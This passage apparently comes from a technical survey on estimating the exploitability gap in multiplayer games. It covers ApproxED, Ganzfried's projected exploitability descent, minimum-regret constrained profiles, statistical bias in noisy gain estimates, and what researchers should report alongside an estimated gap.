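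Martin and Sandholm (2025) propose two solutions in *ApproxED*. In the first, a neural network takes the whole strategy profile as input and produces a response for each player. It can store one response for positive x and another for negative x, so it doesn't have to relearn them. Training adjusts the network to raise the estimated gap while adjusting the profile to lower it.

The second solution keeps ten candidate responses for each player and uses whichever currently does best. If only the best one learned, the others might never become useful, so all ten learn, with more weight on the higher-ranked ones.

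Over 64 trials per game, both versions converged faster than earlier methods in two-player and three-player Kuhn poker. In a three-player version of matching pennies, they converged while all the other methods diverged. The games were small, and Martin and Sandholm compared their methods only with others that also handle continuous actions.

The response functions are more useful for training than for the final evaluation. A profile trained to lower one network's estimate of the gap may have learned to avoid the deviations that network can find while remaining exploitable by others. An evaluator should therefore measure the finished profile with exact best responses or with exploiters not used in its training.

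### What is harder with many players

With more players, evaluators need many more exploiters. Suppose ten agents can each play any seat. In a two-player constant-sum game, one exploiter for each agent in each seat is enough, or 20 in total. In a three-player game, a best response depends on both opponents, so covering every combination takes 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 exploiters. Each result applies only to the two opponents that exploiter faced.

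Noise also becomes a bigger problem. Suppose ten players are at an equilibrium, and each estimated gain has a standard error of 0.1. About half the estimates will be negative. If the evaluator counts these as zero and adds up the rest, the measured gap will average 0.4, although the true gap is zero. Using new games does not remove this bias, but readers can see it if the evaluator reports all the estimated gains, including the negative ones, with their standard errors.

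Exact best responses avoid the noise in games small enough to allow them. Ganzfried's projected exploitability descent uses them throughout training:

1. Find each player's best response to the other players' current strategies by solving a linear program.
2. Calculate how a small change in each strategy would affect the sum of all the players' gains.
3. Move every strategy a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.
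4. Replace any result that is no longer a valid strategy with the nearest valid one.

Unlike in two-player constant-sum games, such steps are not guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, the new method's gap fell almost steadily. Counterfactual regret minimization did very well for several hundred iterations and then got much worse, so its result depended heavily on when it stopped. With six cards, counterfactual regret minimization and fictitious play both did better than the new method throughout.

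Running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then starting the descent from the best profile found gave the best results, with the largest deviation gain below 0.0001. Choosing the best of many profiles is safe here because the gains are exact, but with noisy estimates it would again favour profiles whose gains were underestimated by chance. The method is also far from handling large games. Each player has only 20 information states in the five-card game, and three-player Leduc poker is already too large for Ganzfried's approach.

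### Evaluating a restricted set of strategies

In larger multiplayer games, researchers often work with a short list of learned strategies for each player. To judge how good the list is, they must choose a profile to represent it, and the result depends on that choice. They usually choose an equilibrium among the listed strategies, but it may be very unstable in the full game. For example, if the list contains only Rock and Paper, both players choose Paper in equilibrium, and the gap in the full game is 2.

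Wang and colleagues recommend the minimum-regret constrained profile instead. If X is the set of available strategies and δᵢ(σ) is player i's deviation gain in the full game, this is the profile

σ* = argmin over σ using only X of Σ over i of δᵢ(σ)

The players may use only the listed strategies, but the evaluator counts every possible deviation. The last row of the table above gives the result for Rock and Paper. Choosing Rock a third of the time reduces the gap to 2/3, the lowest possible without Scissors.

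The gap of the minimum-regret profile never rises when a strategy is added to the list, and it reaches zero exactly when the listed strategies can form an equilibrium of the full game. The gap of the restricted equilibrium doesn't track the quality of the list as reliably. Wang and colleagues compared the two on 30 lists of 3 to 13 strategies from random two-player zero-sum games, with payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000. The average gap was about 222 for the minimum-regret profile and 470 for the restricted equilibrium.

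Finding the profile takes a lot of computation because a program must search over mixtures and calculate best responses for each one it tries. Wang and colleagues also tested an approximation that needs less, because it finds best responses only to pure strategies. It assumes that a deviating player can see which pure strategies the others have drawn before responding, so it overstates the gain from deviating. The profiles it selected had an average gap of about 314, still well below that of the restricted equilibrium.

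When even this takes too much computation, they recommend applying the same selection rule to every method. Otherwise, two methods that have found the same strategies can have different gaps. If both have found Rock and Paper, for example, the gap is 2 for a method that reports the restricted equilibrium and 1 for a method that reports an even mixture. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics looked far better than double oracle when each method was scored by its own rule, but it had only a small advantage under a common rule.

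### What to report with an estimated gap

A reader can interpret an estimated gap only with some information about how the researchers obtained it:

- The exploiter's algorithm, network and training budget, ideally with a curve of its gain over training. If the curve is still rising at the end, the estimate is too low.
- The number of seeds for the policy and for the exploiter, counted separately. Ten policies with one exploiter each show how much training varies, but not how much a second exploiter would have found.
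- The number of evaluation games, and whether the researchers chose the best exploiter on those games or on others.
- The meaning of the error bars. Yu and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs, while Martin and Sandholm give standard errors over 64 trials. With 64 trials, a standard error is an eighth of the standard deviation, so bars of the same length mean very different things.
- The convention for combining gains, along with each player's own gain. For example, Martin and Sandholm use "exploitability" for the sum, while Rudolph and colleagues use it for half the sum.
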